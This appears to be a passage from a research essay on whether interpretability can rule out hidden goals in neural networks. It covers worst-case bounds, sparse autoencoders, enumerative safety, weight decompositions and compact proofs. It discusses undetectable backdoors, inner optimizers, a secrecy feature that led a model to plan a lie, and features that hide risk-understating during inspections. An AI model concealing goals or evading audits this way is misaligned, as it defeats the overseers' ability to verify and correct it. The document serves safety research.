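A network can have a high average score and still behave very badly on rare inputs. Suppose it misbehaves on one query in a million. The chance that 100,000 random tests include no such query is 0.999999 to the power 100,000, or about 90%. Researchers would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of including one, and they would then have to notice that something was wrong. If the network answered ten million queries a day, it would misbehave about ten times a day.

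A network with a very small average error can still make rare, large errors. In Agarwal and colleagues' hidden Markov task, the transformer's error averaged 0.000075 bits on sequences of the usual length, and the largest possible error was 2.32 bits. A network that was as wrong as possible on one prediction in 31,000 and exactly right on the rest would have the same average. Nothing suggests that their network behaves like this, but the average can't rule it out.

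Averaging each component's influence over many prompts causes a similar problem. If a component determines the whole answer on one prompt in 10,000 and does nothing on the rest, its average influence is 0.01%, so a researcher looking for important components would probably ignore it.

Deliberate searches for failures help, as Wang and colleagues' search did, but they can miss some. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant behaviour in a classifier that no efficient test will detect.

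### What a worst-case bound would allow

Suppose researchers could show that, on every question, the network's probabilities are within e of those from a known algorithm. If the algorithm gives two outcomes the same probability, the network's probabilities for them can differ by at most 2e. For example, if the algorithm gives each outcome 0.5 and e is 0.01, the network can favour one over the other by at most 0.51 to 0.49. This limit holds whatever the unexplained part of the network contains, even an inner optimizer.

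A small bias can still accumulate. In Bengio and colleagues' random-walk example, the published forecast sets the probability that a number moves up by one instead of down. Suppose the known algorithm always publishes 0.5, and a network within 0.01 of it always publishes 0.51. The number then rises by 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 per step on average, or 0.02n after n steps. Chance spreads the results by about √n (one standard deviation). The two are equal when n is 2,500:

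| Steps | Average rise from the bias | Spread from chance | Probability of ending above the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 0.54 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 100 | 0.98 |

In general, the accumulated bias matches random variation after 1/(4e²) steps. Tightening the bound tenfold, to 0.001, would raise this to 250,000 steps. The acceptable error therefore depends on how many times people will use the system and whether the error's effects add up.

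The network could also steer the number toward a particular value by publishing 0.51 when the number is below it and 0.49 when the number is above it. The number would eventually hover around that value, at an average distance of about 25. Without the bias, a number that started there would be about 80 away on average after 10,000 steps, and it would keep wandering. Accuracy tests wouldn't reveal the bias, as with the steering forecaster described earlier.

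Errors of the same size have much less effect if they don't favour an outcome. If the network published 0.51 or 0.49 at random, the errors would typically move the number by only about 1 over 2,500 steps, instead of 50. Researchers could therefore check both how large the network's departures from the algorithm are and whether they favour some outcome. They would first have to choose which outcomes to check.

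A limit on errors in probability is also too loose for rare harms. If the algorithm gives a harm a probability of 0.011 and the network gives it 0.001, they differ by only 0.01, but the network understates the odds by a factor of about 11. LawZero's guardrail uses log-odds, so a useful bound should limit errors in log-odds.

LawZero's guardrail has a similar accumulation problem, since Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that answers which each pass it could together add too much risk. For a deployment of limited length, they suggest dividing a total risk allowance among the answers. If 10,000 answers equally shared a log-odds allowance of 1, each could add only 0.0001. Designers would have to show how the risks of individual answers combine, which Bengio and colleagues leave to whoever builds a concrete system.

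### Does the explanation have to cover everything?

The strictest standard requires a full account of the network. This is reasonable because rare behaviour can come from any part that researchers haven't explained, and the network that Nanda and colleagues studied kept its memorised answers for a while after it had learned the trigonometric method.

But the standard is stricter than the safety argument needs. If researchers could prove that the unexplained part never changes an answer by more than a tiny amount, they wouldn't need to know how that part works. A full explanation is one way to prove such a bound, and a formal proof that treats the unexplained part as noise might be another.

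A good enough explanation could also replace the network. When Nanda and colleagues substituted their formula for the network's own scores, the error on unseen pairs fell. Anyone who wanted safe modular addition could run the formula and discard the network, along with any unexplained part. For language models, the nearest equivalent is running a transcoder in place of the feed-forward steps. The resulting model agreed with the original on only 50% of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts, which is far from good enough for a usable substitute. It would also keep the original attention steps, which nobody has fully explained.

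### Could the unexplained part hold a planner?

A more lenient standard accepts a partial explanation if the unexplained part is too small to contain a planner. If planners had to be large, researchers could stop once the unexplained part fell below some size.

One difficulty is that even a small unexplained share of a large network contains many parameters. One percent of a model with 8 billion parameters is 80 million, about 30 times as many as in the transformer that Agarwal and colleagues trained to do inference in hidden Markov models. Planning as inference uses much the same arithmetic, so there is little reason to expect a planner to need far more parameters. A planner for a simple problem needs very few. The one that ordered the spare part used six weights, four for Tuesday and two for Monday.

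Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network trained by reinforcement learning on a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and some moves can't be undone. They found that the network forms plans that predict its own actions about 50 steps ahead. It also learned to walk in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute.

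Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out part of the mechanism. The network stores its plan as a map of the directions in which it will push boxes at each location. One set of weights extends the plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. When part of a plan fails, negative values travel back along it and erase the last few steps, so another plan can take its place. The weights are convolutional, so the network applies the same ones at every location and doesn't need more for a larger board. The 2024 study extended the network to much larger puzzles than it was trained on. Neither study looked for the smallest network that can plan.

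*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), as its title indicates, links planning in language models to their size. This is some evidence that a small unexplained part of a network is unlikely to plan, but the size at which planning appears in a whole language model doesn't tell us how small a planner can be, especially one that can use the rest of the network's computation. In LawZero's design, for example, the Predictor has to estimate the effects of publishing its own forecasts. An unexplained part that could read those estimates wouldn't need its own model of the world, only a preferred outcome and a way to nudge the answer towards it.

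In the random walk, the network needs even less than that. It can steer the outcome toward a value without planning, by storing one number, comparing it with the current position and adding or subtracting 0.01.

The unexplained part's worst-case effect on the answers and the information that reaches it therefore matter more than its size. If it received no information about the effects of the network's answers, it would be much harder for it to steer those effects. Attribution graphs can't currently show whether it receives such information, because their error nodes have outgoing connections but no incoming ones.

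### What a partial explanation is worth

Under the least demanding standard, a partial explanation changes the odds of a hidden goal but doesn't settle the question. Suppose, as before, that the odds that a network contains an inner optimizer are 1 to 9. Researchers explain 90% of the network and find no optimizer there. Assume that an optimizer is equally likely to be anywhere in the network and that the researchers would recognise one in the part they explained. The probability of finding none is then 0.1 if the network contains an optimizer and 1 if it doesn't, so the odds fall to 1 to 90.

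Explaining 90% of a network could be strong evidence against an optimizer or almost none, depending mostly on whether an optimizer is equally likely to be anywhere in the network. Interpretability methods are best at explaining computation that is frequent and has large effects, so an optimizer that acted only in rare situations would tend to be in the unexplained part. If there were an 80% chance that any optimizer was in the unexplained tenth, the odds that the network contains one would fall only to about 1 to 11.

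This seems the right way to treat current evidence, because no explanation of a language model comes with a useful worst-case bound. It also suggests what to explain next. Raising an average score from 0.90 to 0.95 by explaining more ordinary text might barely change the odds. Explaining how the network handles questions about its own shutdown could change them much more, even if such questions are a tiny share of its inputs.

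## How does this compare with listing every feature and checking each one?

Researchers who can't guess where a goal might be could try to list everything a network represents and check each item. This plan, called enumerative safety, doesn't depend on recognising an algorithm, so it could in principle apply to a network whose procedure matches no known algorithm.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues use "feature" to mean a property of the input that a network represents, such as a dog's snout in a picture. They argued that a list of all the features would help researchers show that certain kinds of circuit don't exist anywhere in a network. Testing can't show this because it covers only the inputs that someone tries. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Olah hoped that such a list might eventually support claims like "a model will never lie", but he called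 the idea vague and highly speculative.

Elhage and colleagues hoped to show that a network's features for deception play no part in particular circuits, rather than that the list contains no such features. A model of the world has to represent bad behaviour, as Bengio and colleagues accept for their Predictor. Researchers would therefore need to know how the network uses each feature as well as what the feature represents.

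### Why the neurons don't provide the list

If each neuron represented one feature, researchers could list the features by listing the neurons. But in language models, most neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

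d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the network multiplies the stored vector by that feature's direction entry by entry, adds up the products and replaces negative results with zero. If only feature 1 is active, the stored vector is (1, 0). The three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0, so the network recovers the feature exactly. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) and each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. Sharing dimensions therefore works well only when features are rarely active together.

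Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress 20 features into five numbers and then recover them. When the features were always active, the networks kept only the five most important. When the features were usually inactive, the networks stored more than five in overlapping directions.

Superposition also breaks the natural way to build a list, which is to find one feature, remove its direction and look for the next. In the example, removing d₁ leaves feature 2 pointing straight up and feature 3 straight down. Removing feature 2's remaining direction then deletes feature 3 too, so the search finds only features 1 and 2.

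Bricken and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by training networks without superposition, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things. Suppose a network has a single on-off neuron to represent four equally common features, each followed by a different word. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the network can predict the next word with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has three equally likely options, for an average loss of 0.82. If the neuron responds to two of the features, there are always two equally likely options and the loss is 0.69. Training to predict words therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features.

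### Recovering features with a sparse autoencoder

The more common remedy is to leave the network alone and train a second one, a sparse autoencoder, on its activations. The autoencoder rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of learned directions dᵢ, each multiplied by a strength fᵢ that can't be negative:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here b is a fixed offset. Training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty proportional to the total strength, Σᵢ fᵢ. The learned directions form a dictionary, and researchers label each one by reading the texts that activate it.

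The penalty is needed because the approximation alone doesn't determine the strengths. In the example with three directions, strengths of (1, 1, 0) and (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) produce the same vector, since the three directions add up to zero. The penalty selects (1, 1, 0), which has the smaller total.

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its feed-forward step. They trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 features and studied one with 4,096 in detail. Most of its features were much easier to interpret than the neurons.

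### What the list for Claude 3 Sonnet contains

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from the middle of the model. In the largest, about 65% of the features were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million in use. Each dictionary had fewer than 300 features active on a typical token and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

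Many features had the effects their labels suggested. One was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When Templeton and colleagues held this feature at ten times its maximum strength, the model described itself as the bridge.

Even the largest dictionary was far from complete. The model could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. A concept's frequency in the training text largely determined whether it had its own feature. A dictionary with 12 million features in use had roughly an even chance of including a concept that appeared once in 12 million tokens. A trigger for bad behaviour could easily appear only once in a billion tokens, and researchers would need around a billion features in use, about 80 times as many, to have the same chance of including it.

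Templeton and colleagues think the model probably has orders of magnitude more features than they found. They estimate that finding the rest, in every layer, would take much more computation than training the model did, and they call that untenable.

The dictionary included features related to deception, secrecy and what the researchers call treacherous turns. When they strengthened the secrecy feature, the model wrote a plan in its scratchpad to lie to the user. But they warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. The texts that most strongly activated the treacherous-turn feature were ordinary complaints, such as that companies add advertising once they dominate a market. Finding the feature shows that the model represents betrayal, as any model trained on human writing probably would.

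They also found it harder to test whether a feature is active whenever its concept is present than to test whether the concept is present whenever the feature is active. A safety check would need both tests. An auditor can conclude little from an inactive deception feature unless that feature is reliably active during deception.

### Errors in the list

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still contain the wrong features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns they had fixed at random values. The partly random versions scored nearly as well as the trained ones for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better for editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). The paper also reports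 that, on artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, but Claude's 65% can't be read as the share of its features that researchers have found.

The entries also depend on the size of the dictionary. One San Francisco feature in Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary split into two in the next and eleven in the largest. Some of this splitting is useful detail, but the penalty can also favor entries that the network doesn't use. When features 1 and 2 are active together in the earlier example, describing them takes a total strength of 2. A new direction halfway between them would describe the same vector with a strength of 1. If the two often occur together, training may add this combination as if it were a separate feature.

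Absorption is a worse error for safety. Suppose a network has a general feature for understating a risk and a more specific one for understating it during an inspection, with perpendicular directions. In an accurate dictionary, both entries would be active during an inspection, with a total strength of 2. A dictionary could instead merge the two directions into the specific entry and leave the general one inactive. This would reconstruct the activations equally well with a strength of only 1.41 (the square root of 2). *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that, in a family of similar autoencoders, more absorption always lowers the penalty when one feature implies another. An auditor who monitored the general entry would find it working normally except during inspections.

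### A goal may not be on the list at all

Even a perfect dictionary would not show how the network combines its features. In the fault example, a network might have three features: a positive test result, operators nearby and a low probability of a fault. An auditor could reasonably approve all three, since a predictor of machine faults may need to represent each one. The danger would be a connection that makes the network report a low probability whenever operators are nearby. With 12 million features there are about 72 trillion pairs to check, and a goal could involve more than two features.

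The forecaster that steered the random walk is a similar case, because nothing it stores or computes would look suspicious in a network that makes forecasts.

Some of the quantities a network computes may also have no meaning outside the procedure that uses them. A counter in a loop or a message in belief propagation may correspond to nothing in the text, so nobody could label it from the texts that activate it. A network can also favour an outcome without having a feature for doing so, as with the thousand small rules that together kept the machine running. Enumerative safety through features assumes that anything important a network does has an explicit representation, which is a strong assumption about systems whose designers didn't choose their internal structure.

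Supporters have answers to some of these objections. Elhage and colleagues always intended to study circuits as well as features, and attribution graphs are an attempt to do so. Olah expects features to form families, such as the same detector at many angles, which would let people understand millions of features by learning how they are organised. Other AI systems could also do the labelling, though he notes that auditors would then have to trust those systems.

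Templeton and colleagues point out that a concept without its own feature may be represented by a combination of other features. Features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. This is a fair answer to the complaint about missing boroughs, but it makes checking features one by one less useful, because a dangerous concept could be a combination of features that look harmless.

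### Where the programme stands

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that they were deprioritizing fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. They had tested whether autoencoder features help detect harmful requests to a chat model, including requests disguised by tricks that hadn't appeared in training. A linear probe on the raw activations detected nearly all of them. Probes restricted to a few autoencoder features did almost as well on familiar requests but worse on the new tricks, where the team had predicted they would do better.

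Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple baselines matched the autoencoders on several tasks, though they don't rule out other uses. Smith and colleagues still value the features for exploring unexplained behaviour. The features helped them find formatting differences between their datasets that a probe could have exploited. They also mention that a variant, the Matryoshka autoencoder, seems to reduce absorption substantially.

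These experiments are only indirect evidence about enumerative safety. In an online exchange about the results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even with a perfect dictionary, probes on a few features might not generalise better than ordinary probes. This seems right, since the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept. But he accepted that people who saw sparse autoencoders as a step towards an exhaustive and accurate account probably have "a big update to make". His own hopes never depended on completeness, and he expects that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, approximate interpretability will already be useful now.

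Some newer work on large models examines selected representations instead of attempting a full list. Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* studies the small set that a model is ready to put into words. It reports that these representations carry the intermediate steps of silent reasoning. When the researchers blocked them, the model still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning abilities. If elaborate planning always had to pass through this workspace, auditors would have much less to examine. Simpler biases might not, though, because most of the model's processing happens elsewhere.

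### Listing the weights instead

Other researchers decompose a network's weights instead of its activations, which helps anyone who wants a complete account. Nobody knows how many features a network has, but its weights are a fixed set of numbers, so researchers can check whether the parts add up to them.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix W into simple pieces and a leftover:

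W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each piece measures how much of the direction v_c is in its input and adds that amount of the direction u_c to its output, so *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes the pieces as mechanisms that read and write. The leftover Δ is whatever the pieces don't account for.

Training also pushes down the number of pieces needed on each input. A separate network estimates which pieces are needed, and Bushnaq and colleagues require that any combination of the others can be removed, wholly or partly, without changing the output. To enforce this, an optimiser searches for the combination of removals that changes the output most, and training penalises that change. Removing all the supposedly unneeded pieces at once would be too weak a test, because large effects could cancel. If one piece added 5 to an answer's score and another subtracted 5, removing both would leave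 the score unchanged.

They decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position. The table shows how well the pieces replace the model when the leftover is removed. The last column gives the share of its training computation that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

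| Version | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the pieces with some estimated importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The pieces nearly add up to the model, but the 205 used to explain each input reproduce it much less accurately. A deliberate search for damaging removals gave more discouraging results. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's outputs was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete robustness might not be desirable, and the real network never runs with these pieces partly removed. Still, the result shows that pieces labelled unnecessary can have large effects in the wrong combination, which matters if researchers want to ignore them.

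The method also takes a lot of computation. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce this by decomposing only the parts that handle chosen inputs and putting everything else into one catch-all component. They extracted the part of a four-layer transformer that handles CSS, the language for styling web pages, with about 7% of the computation of the published decomposition. Someone could similarly target questions about the network's own shutdown. The catch-all would then hold most of the network, so this could be used to study a suspected problem but would not produce a complete list.

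### What each method would notice

In the fault example, suppose researchers find an internal quantity that tracks whether operators are nearby. An auditor checking a list of features one by one would probably approve it. But if the researchers had claimed beforehand that the network runs belief propagation on the graph of Fault and Test, the quantity would be an anomaly, because the algorithm has no such variable. The auditor could then see that it needs explaining without recognising it as dangerous.

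This advantage is smaller for a Predictor that answers questions about almost anything, because its graph would include operators too. The anomaly would then have to be an unexpected connection. The network would be departing from the algorithm if changing its value for the presence of operators changed its answer about a fault, even though the graph had no path between the two. Researchers could check this only if they had specified the graph's connections in advance, which would be an enormous task for a general Predictor.

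Identifying a known algorithm also lets researchers see what they have failed to find. If the algorithm requires a message from the left branch of a tree and they can't find one, its absence is evidence against their claim. A list of features doesn't show what is missing from it. Templeton and colleagues noticed that some boroughs were missing from theirs only because they already knew the boroughs' names, and nobody has an independent inventory of the ways a network could pursue a goal.

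Comparing a network with a known algorithm produces many false alarms, because every departure from the algorithm stands out, including the harmless ones that even tiny networks make. Listing features avoids this problem, and researchers can start a list for any network without first identifying its algorithm.

Both methods leave something unexplained. A feature dictionary leaves out part of the activations, a weight decomposition leaves Δ and the effects of supposedly unneeded pieces, and identifying a known algorithm leaves a residual. In each case, the safety argument needs a separate claim that the remainder can't change the answers enough to matter.

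The two methods could also work together. Researchers testing for belief propagation currently have to search for the messages, and a flexible enough search can find them even in a random network. If a weight decomposition supplied the candidate parts without reference to any algorithm, researchers could check whether those parts carry out the algorithm's steps, and a match would be much less likely to happen by chance. Bushnaq and colleagues traced how the parts from their decomposition close brackets and choose gendered pronouns. A natural next test would be a small network trained on a tree, where the correct messages are known.

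## Can the explanation be turned into a proof?

A mathematical proof about the trained weights could show that the unexplained part of a network is harmless on every input, which tests on sampled inputs can't show. Researchers have written proofs about the weights of very small networks.

The most obvious way to prove something about a network is to run it on every possible input and record the results. This works for any network, but the proof is far too long if the network reads more than a few words. A compact proof is a formal guarantee that is much shorter because it uses an understanding of the network's mechanism.

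### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced the idea with a task called Max-of-K, in which a network reads K whole numbers between 0 and 63 and outputs the largest. They trained 151 transformers on sequences of four numbers, each from a different random starting point. Each had one layer, one attention head, vectors of 32 numbers and no feed-forward step. On average, the transformers answered 99.92% of all possible sequences correctly.

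The theorems they prove have the form:

average score over all inputs ≥ b

Here the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so b is a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Each proof consists of a program that reads a network's weights and returns b, and an argument that b can't exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Gross and colleagues write the argument only once, but checking the guarantee for a particular network requires running the program. They therefore measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs.

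With four numbers there are 64⁴ sequences, or about 16.8 million. Running the network on all of them takes about 2⁴⁷ operations (141 trillion) and gives the exact accuracy. Every additional number multiplies the work by at least 64.

### How knowing the mechanism shortens the proof

In the trained networks, the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, and the network then copies whatever the head attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. In the sequence 12, 40, 37, 5, the number 40 gets about 41 times as much weight as 37, and the other two get almost none, so the network outputs 40.

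A proof can use the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the network answers 40 when 12 is the only distracting number, and also when 37 is, then it must answer 40 when both appear, because a mixture of the two can't distort the average more than the worse one does alone. Gross and colleagues therefore check only combinations of three numbers: the largest, the last (which the network uses to decide where to attend) and one other. They assume the least favourable order. There are at most 64³ (about 262,000) combinations. This "cubic" proof takes about 2²⁵ operations (34 million), roughly four million times fewer than checking every sequence, and guarantees at least 95.3% accuracy, averaged over the 151 networks.

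The number of combinations doesn't grow with the length of the sequence, although each one takes slightly more work for longer sequences. For 20 numbers, checking every sequence would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof ran in under two minutes and guaranteed at least 88.4% accuracy. It guaranteed at least 94.1% for 5 numbers and 91.4% for 10.

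Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies in all: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of a faster one that never goes through all the combinations of three numbers. The faster proofs handle the parts of the network separately and assume the worst of each. This can be very wasteful, as an invented example shows. Suppose the largest number is either A or B, and two parts of the network contribute to the right answer's lead over its rivals:

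| Largest number | Lead from part 1 | Lead from part 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 to 1, depending on a third number |
| B | 0 | 10 to 11, depending on a third number |

The total lead is always at least 10. But if researchers take the worst value of each part separately, they get 0 + 0, which guarantees nothing, because they have combined part 1's worst case, B, with part 2's worst case, A. If they know that part 2 hardly depends on the third number, they can add its average (0.5 for A and 10.5 for B) to part 1, which gives 10.5 in both cases. They then subtract the largest possible shortfall from the average, 0.5, and recover the lead of 10. In the real networks, this trick doubled the guarantee:

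| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Combinations of three numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Parts bounded separately, with the averaging trick | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Parts bounded separately, without it | 34.9% | 2²¹ |
| As in the third row, with a cheaper bound on attention | 31.6% | 2²¹ |

The last three proofs take about the same amount of computation here because the vocabulary is so small. The faster attention bound would save more with a larger vocabulary.

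Shorter proofs therefore gave weaker guarantees, but a better understanding of the network allowed a stronger guarantee from a proof of the same length. Gross and colleagues also compared networks using the same type of proof. Some of the shorter proofs replace the table of attention scores with a single pattern in which larger numbers score higher. The closer a network's table was to that pattern, the stronger its guarantee tended to be.

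The tests described earlier replace the unexplained parts of a network with averages or with values from other inputs. A proof can instead use pessimal ablation, which gives those parts the most damaging values they could take. If the network still answers correctly, nothing hidden in those parts can make its answer wrong for that input.

### Small errors that might add up

The attention table, which is the product of four smaller matrices, shows what goes wrong. Almost all of it is a single pattern in which larger numbers score higher, about 620 times as strong as the next pattern. The rest looks random and seems to do nothing useful.

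If researchers multiply the four matrices together, they can confirm that the leftover part is small. To write a shorter proof, they have to approximate each matrix separately and bound how the leftovers, which Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, could combine. When Gross and colleagues did this, the bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless.

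Suppose the right answer leads by 0.5 and 100 unexplained parts can each move that lead by 0.01 in either direction. If the directions are random, the total shift is typically about 0.1, and the chance that it reaches 0.5 is less than one in a million. But if all 100 push against the right answer, the total is 1 and the answer changes. A proof has to allow for that case unless someone can show that it doesn't happen. In a deep network, later layers may also amplify errors from earlier ones. If each of 20 layers could double an error in the worst case, the bound on the final error would be about a million times the original error.

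In Filan's interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross accepts that multiplying matrices is feasible even in large networks. The difficulty comes from the nonlinear steps between these multiplications, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, because researchers have to consider every way those steps could interact. That can be as much work as running the network on every input.

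Gross suggests that engineers could keep training the network to suppress noise that does nothing, until a proof becomes possible. Some noise can't be removed because it is a side effect of computation that matters elsewhere. For that noise, he suggests systematically rearranging the network so that the interference has a known limit. For example, random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly always almost perpendicular, but confirming this means comparing every pair, whereas directions chosen by a rule could be guaranteed to be almost perpendicular. He told Filan that he had found no fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up.

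When the worry is an inner optimizer, it is reasonable to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Random errors rarely all push the same way, but a component that pursues an outcome would push consistently towards it. Treating the unexplained part as noise assumes that it contains no such component, which is what the safety argument is supposed to establish.

### Proofs for modular addition and permutations

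In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) later applied the method to networks with a feed-forward step. These networks add modulo 59 by the Pizza method, which averages two points on a circle. Earlier studies had described what goes into the feed-forward step and what comes out, but had confirmed the connection between the two only by running every input.

Yip and colleagues found that the feed-forward step estimates an area under a curve. For each wave of frequency k, the sum over neurons approximates:

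∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs over a full circle, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, at its own angle φ. The result is largest when c is the right answer. The network's error in computing this score is then the difference between the sum of the rectangles and the true area, and bounding that difference is an old problem in numerical analysis.

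They could prove a limit on the error without running any inputs, because the curve's slope never exceeds 2. The limit holds for every a, b and c. For the four frequencies in their main network, the proven limits were between 48% and 70% of the average size of the integral, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%. The limits are loose because gaps between rectangles partly cancel overlaps elsewhere, and they didn't know how to account for this without much more computation. The proof also covers only part of the feed-forward step, because they split ReLU into a linear half and an absolute-value half, and the limits apply only to the second.

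The analysis also corrected an earlier description. The main network's attention is constant, so it should have been using the Pizza method, but the Pizza formula explained 86% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula explained 98%. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weaker wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency, which compensates where the Pizza method is unreliable.

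Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible questions. Their proof works as follows:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Find the lead that the right answer has in the idealised network.
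3. For each question, find the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the questions for which the lead exceeds the difference.

For example, if the right answer leads by 5 and the two networks can differ by at most 3, the real network must also be right. A symmetry in the idealised network makes its lead the same for every question, so step 2 needs only one run. The whole check took 0.75 seconds on average, while trying every question took 2.20 seconds. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but an accuracy close to zero for most of the others.

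Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of those networks departed from the explanation, for example by lacking neurons that it required. An earlier explanation of the same networks always produced a guarantee of 0%, even though interventions had seemed to support it. The same interventions gave similar results on a network for which that explanation couldn't be correct.

Proofs avoid a weakness of interchange interventions, where a flexible enough mapping can make a false description look perfect. The program that computes the guarantee must be valid for any explanation it receives, so a false explanation can lead only to a poor guarantee. Wu and colleagues point out that a poor guarantee is weaker evidence, because researchers may have made overly pessimistic assumptions when they turned a good explanation into a proof.

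### Finding a proof and checking one

The length of a proof measures how much work it takes to check, which can be very different from how much work it takes to find. Finding two numbers whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 works. For Max-of-K, a proof that checks every sequence is long but takes no thought to devise. The cubic proof takes under two minutes to check, but researchers had to study the network at length to find it.

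This distinction matters for larger networks, where Gross hopes to use crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of all the layers together. Researchers would first calculate how well the network would perform if the crosscoder described it perfectly. They would then put a limit on how much the crosscoder's errors could change that result, including any interactions between pairs of features that it leaves out. The computation used to train the crosscoder wouldn't count towards the length of the proof. But Gross told Filan that the guarantees would almost certainly be worthless unless the crosscoder had nearly as many features as there were examples in the data. His team planned to skip the full proof and use the size of the interactions to find where the explanation was worst. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) takes this approach and leaves a formal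 proof for later work. It identifies the difficulty of writing proofs by hand as the main bottleneck for larger networks.

AI systems might relieve that bottleneck. If software can check a proof, it doesn't matter whether a person or an untrusted AI wrote it. Gross also sees proofs as a good target for automated interpretability, because researchers can grade a proof by its length and the guarantee it gives. Neuron labels written by an AI are hard to grade and may be plausible but wrong. Manifund's *formally verified autoresearch for theoretical mech interp* is a funding proposal for a pilot between August and November 2026. AI agents would work on interpretability theory, and the pilot would accept only proofs that pass the checker Lean. This is still a plan, so it is not yet evidence that AI-written proofs help.

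Better provers would make proofs easier to find, but they couldn't shorten the shortest proof that exists. If every valid proof about a network were too long to check, an AI could help only by changing the network. A checker also confirms only that a theorem follows from its assumptions. Coppola reports checking his proofs about transformers and belief propagation in Lean, but his theorem still can't be used to tell a safe network from a dangerous one.

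Two other papers from 2026 prove results about networks, but neither gives a compact proof of accuracy. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) presents algorithms that find a circuit, a subset of a network's parts, and guarantee that it agrees with the whole network throughout a continuous region of inputs. Safety needs this kind of worst-case guarantee, but the comparison is between the network and a part of itself, not a known algorithm. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised networks for modular addition, built from simple waves, almost surely reach perfect accuracy as they grow wider. To apply that result to a trained network, researchers would still have to show how far it is from the idealised one.

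### Heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded Gross and colleagues' work, doubts that proofs will ever cover large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that the notion of proof is too strict. A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, even accidentally, and each possible interaction loosens the guarantee.

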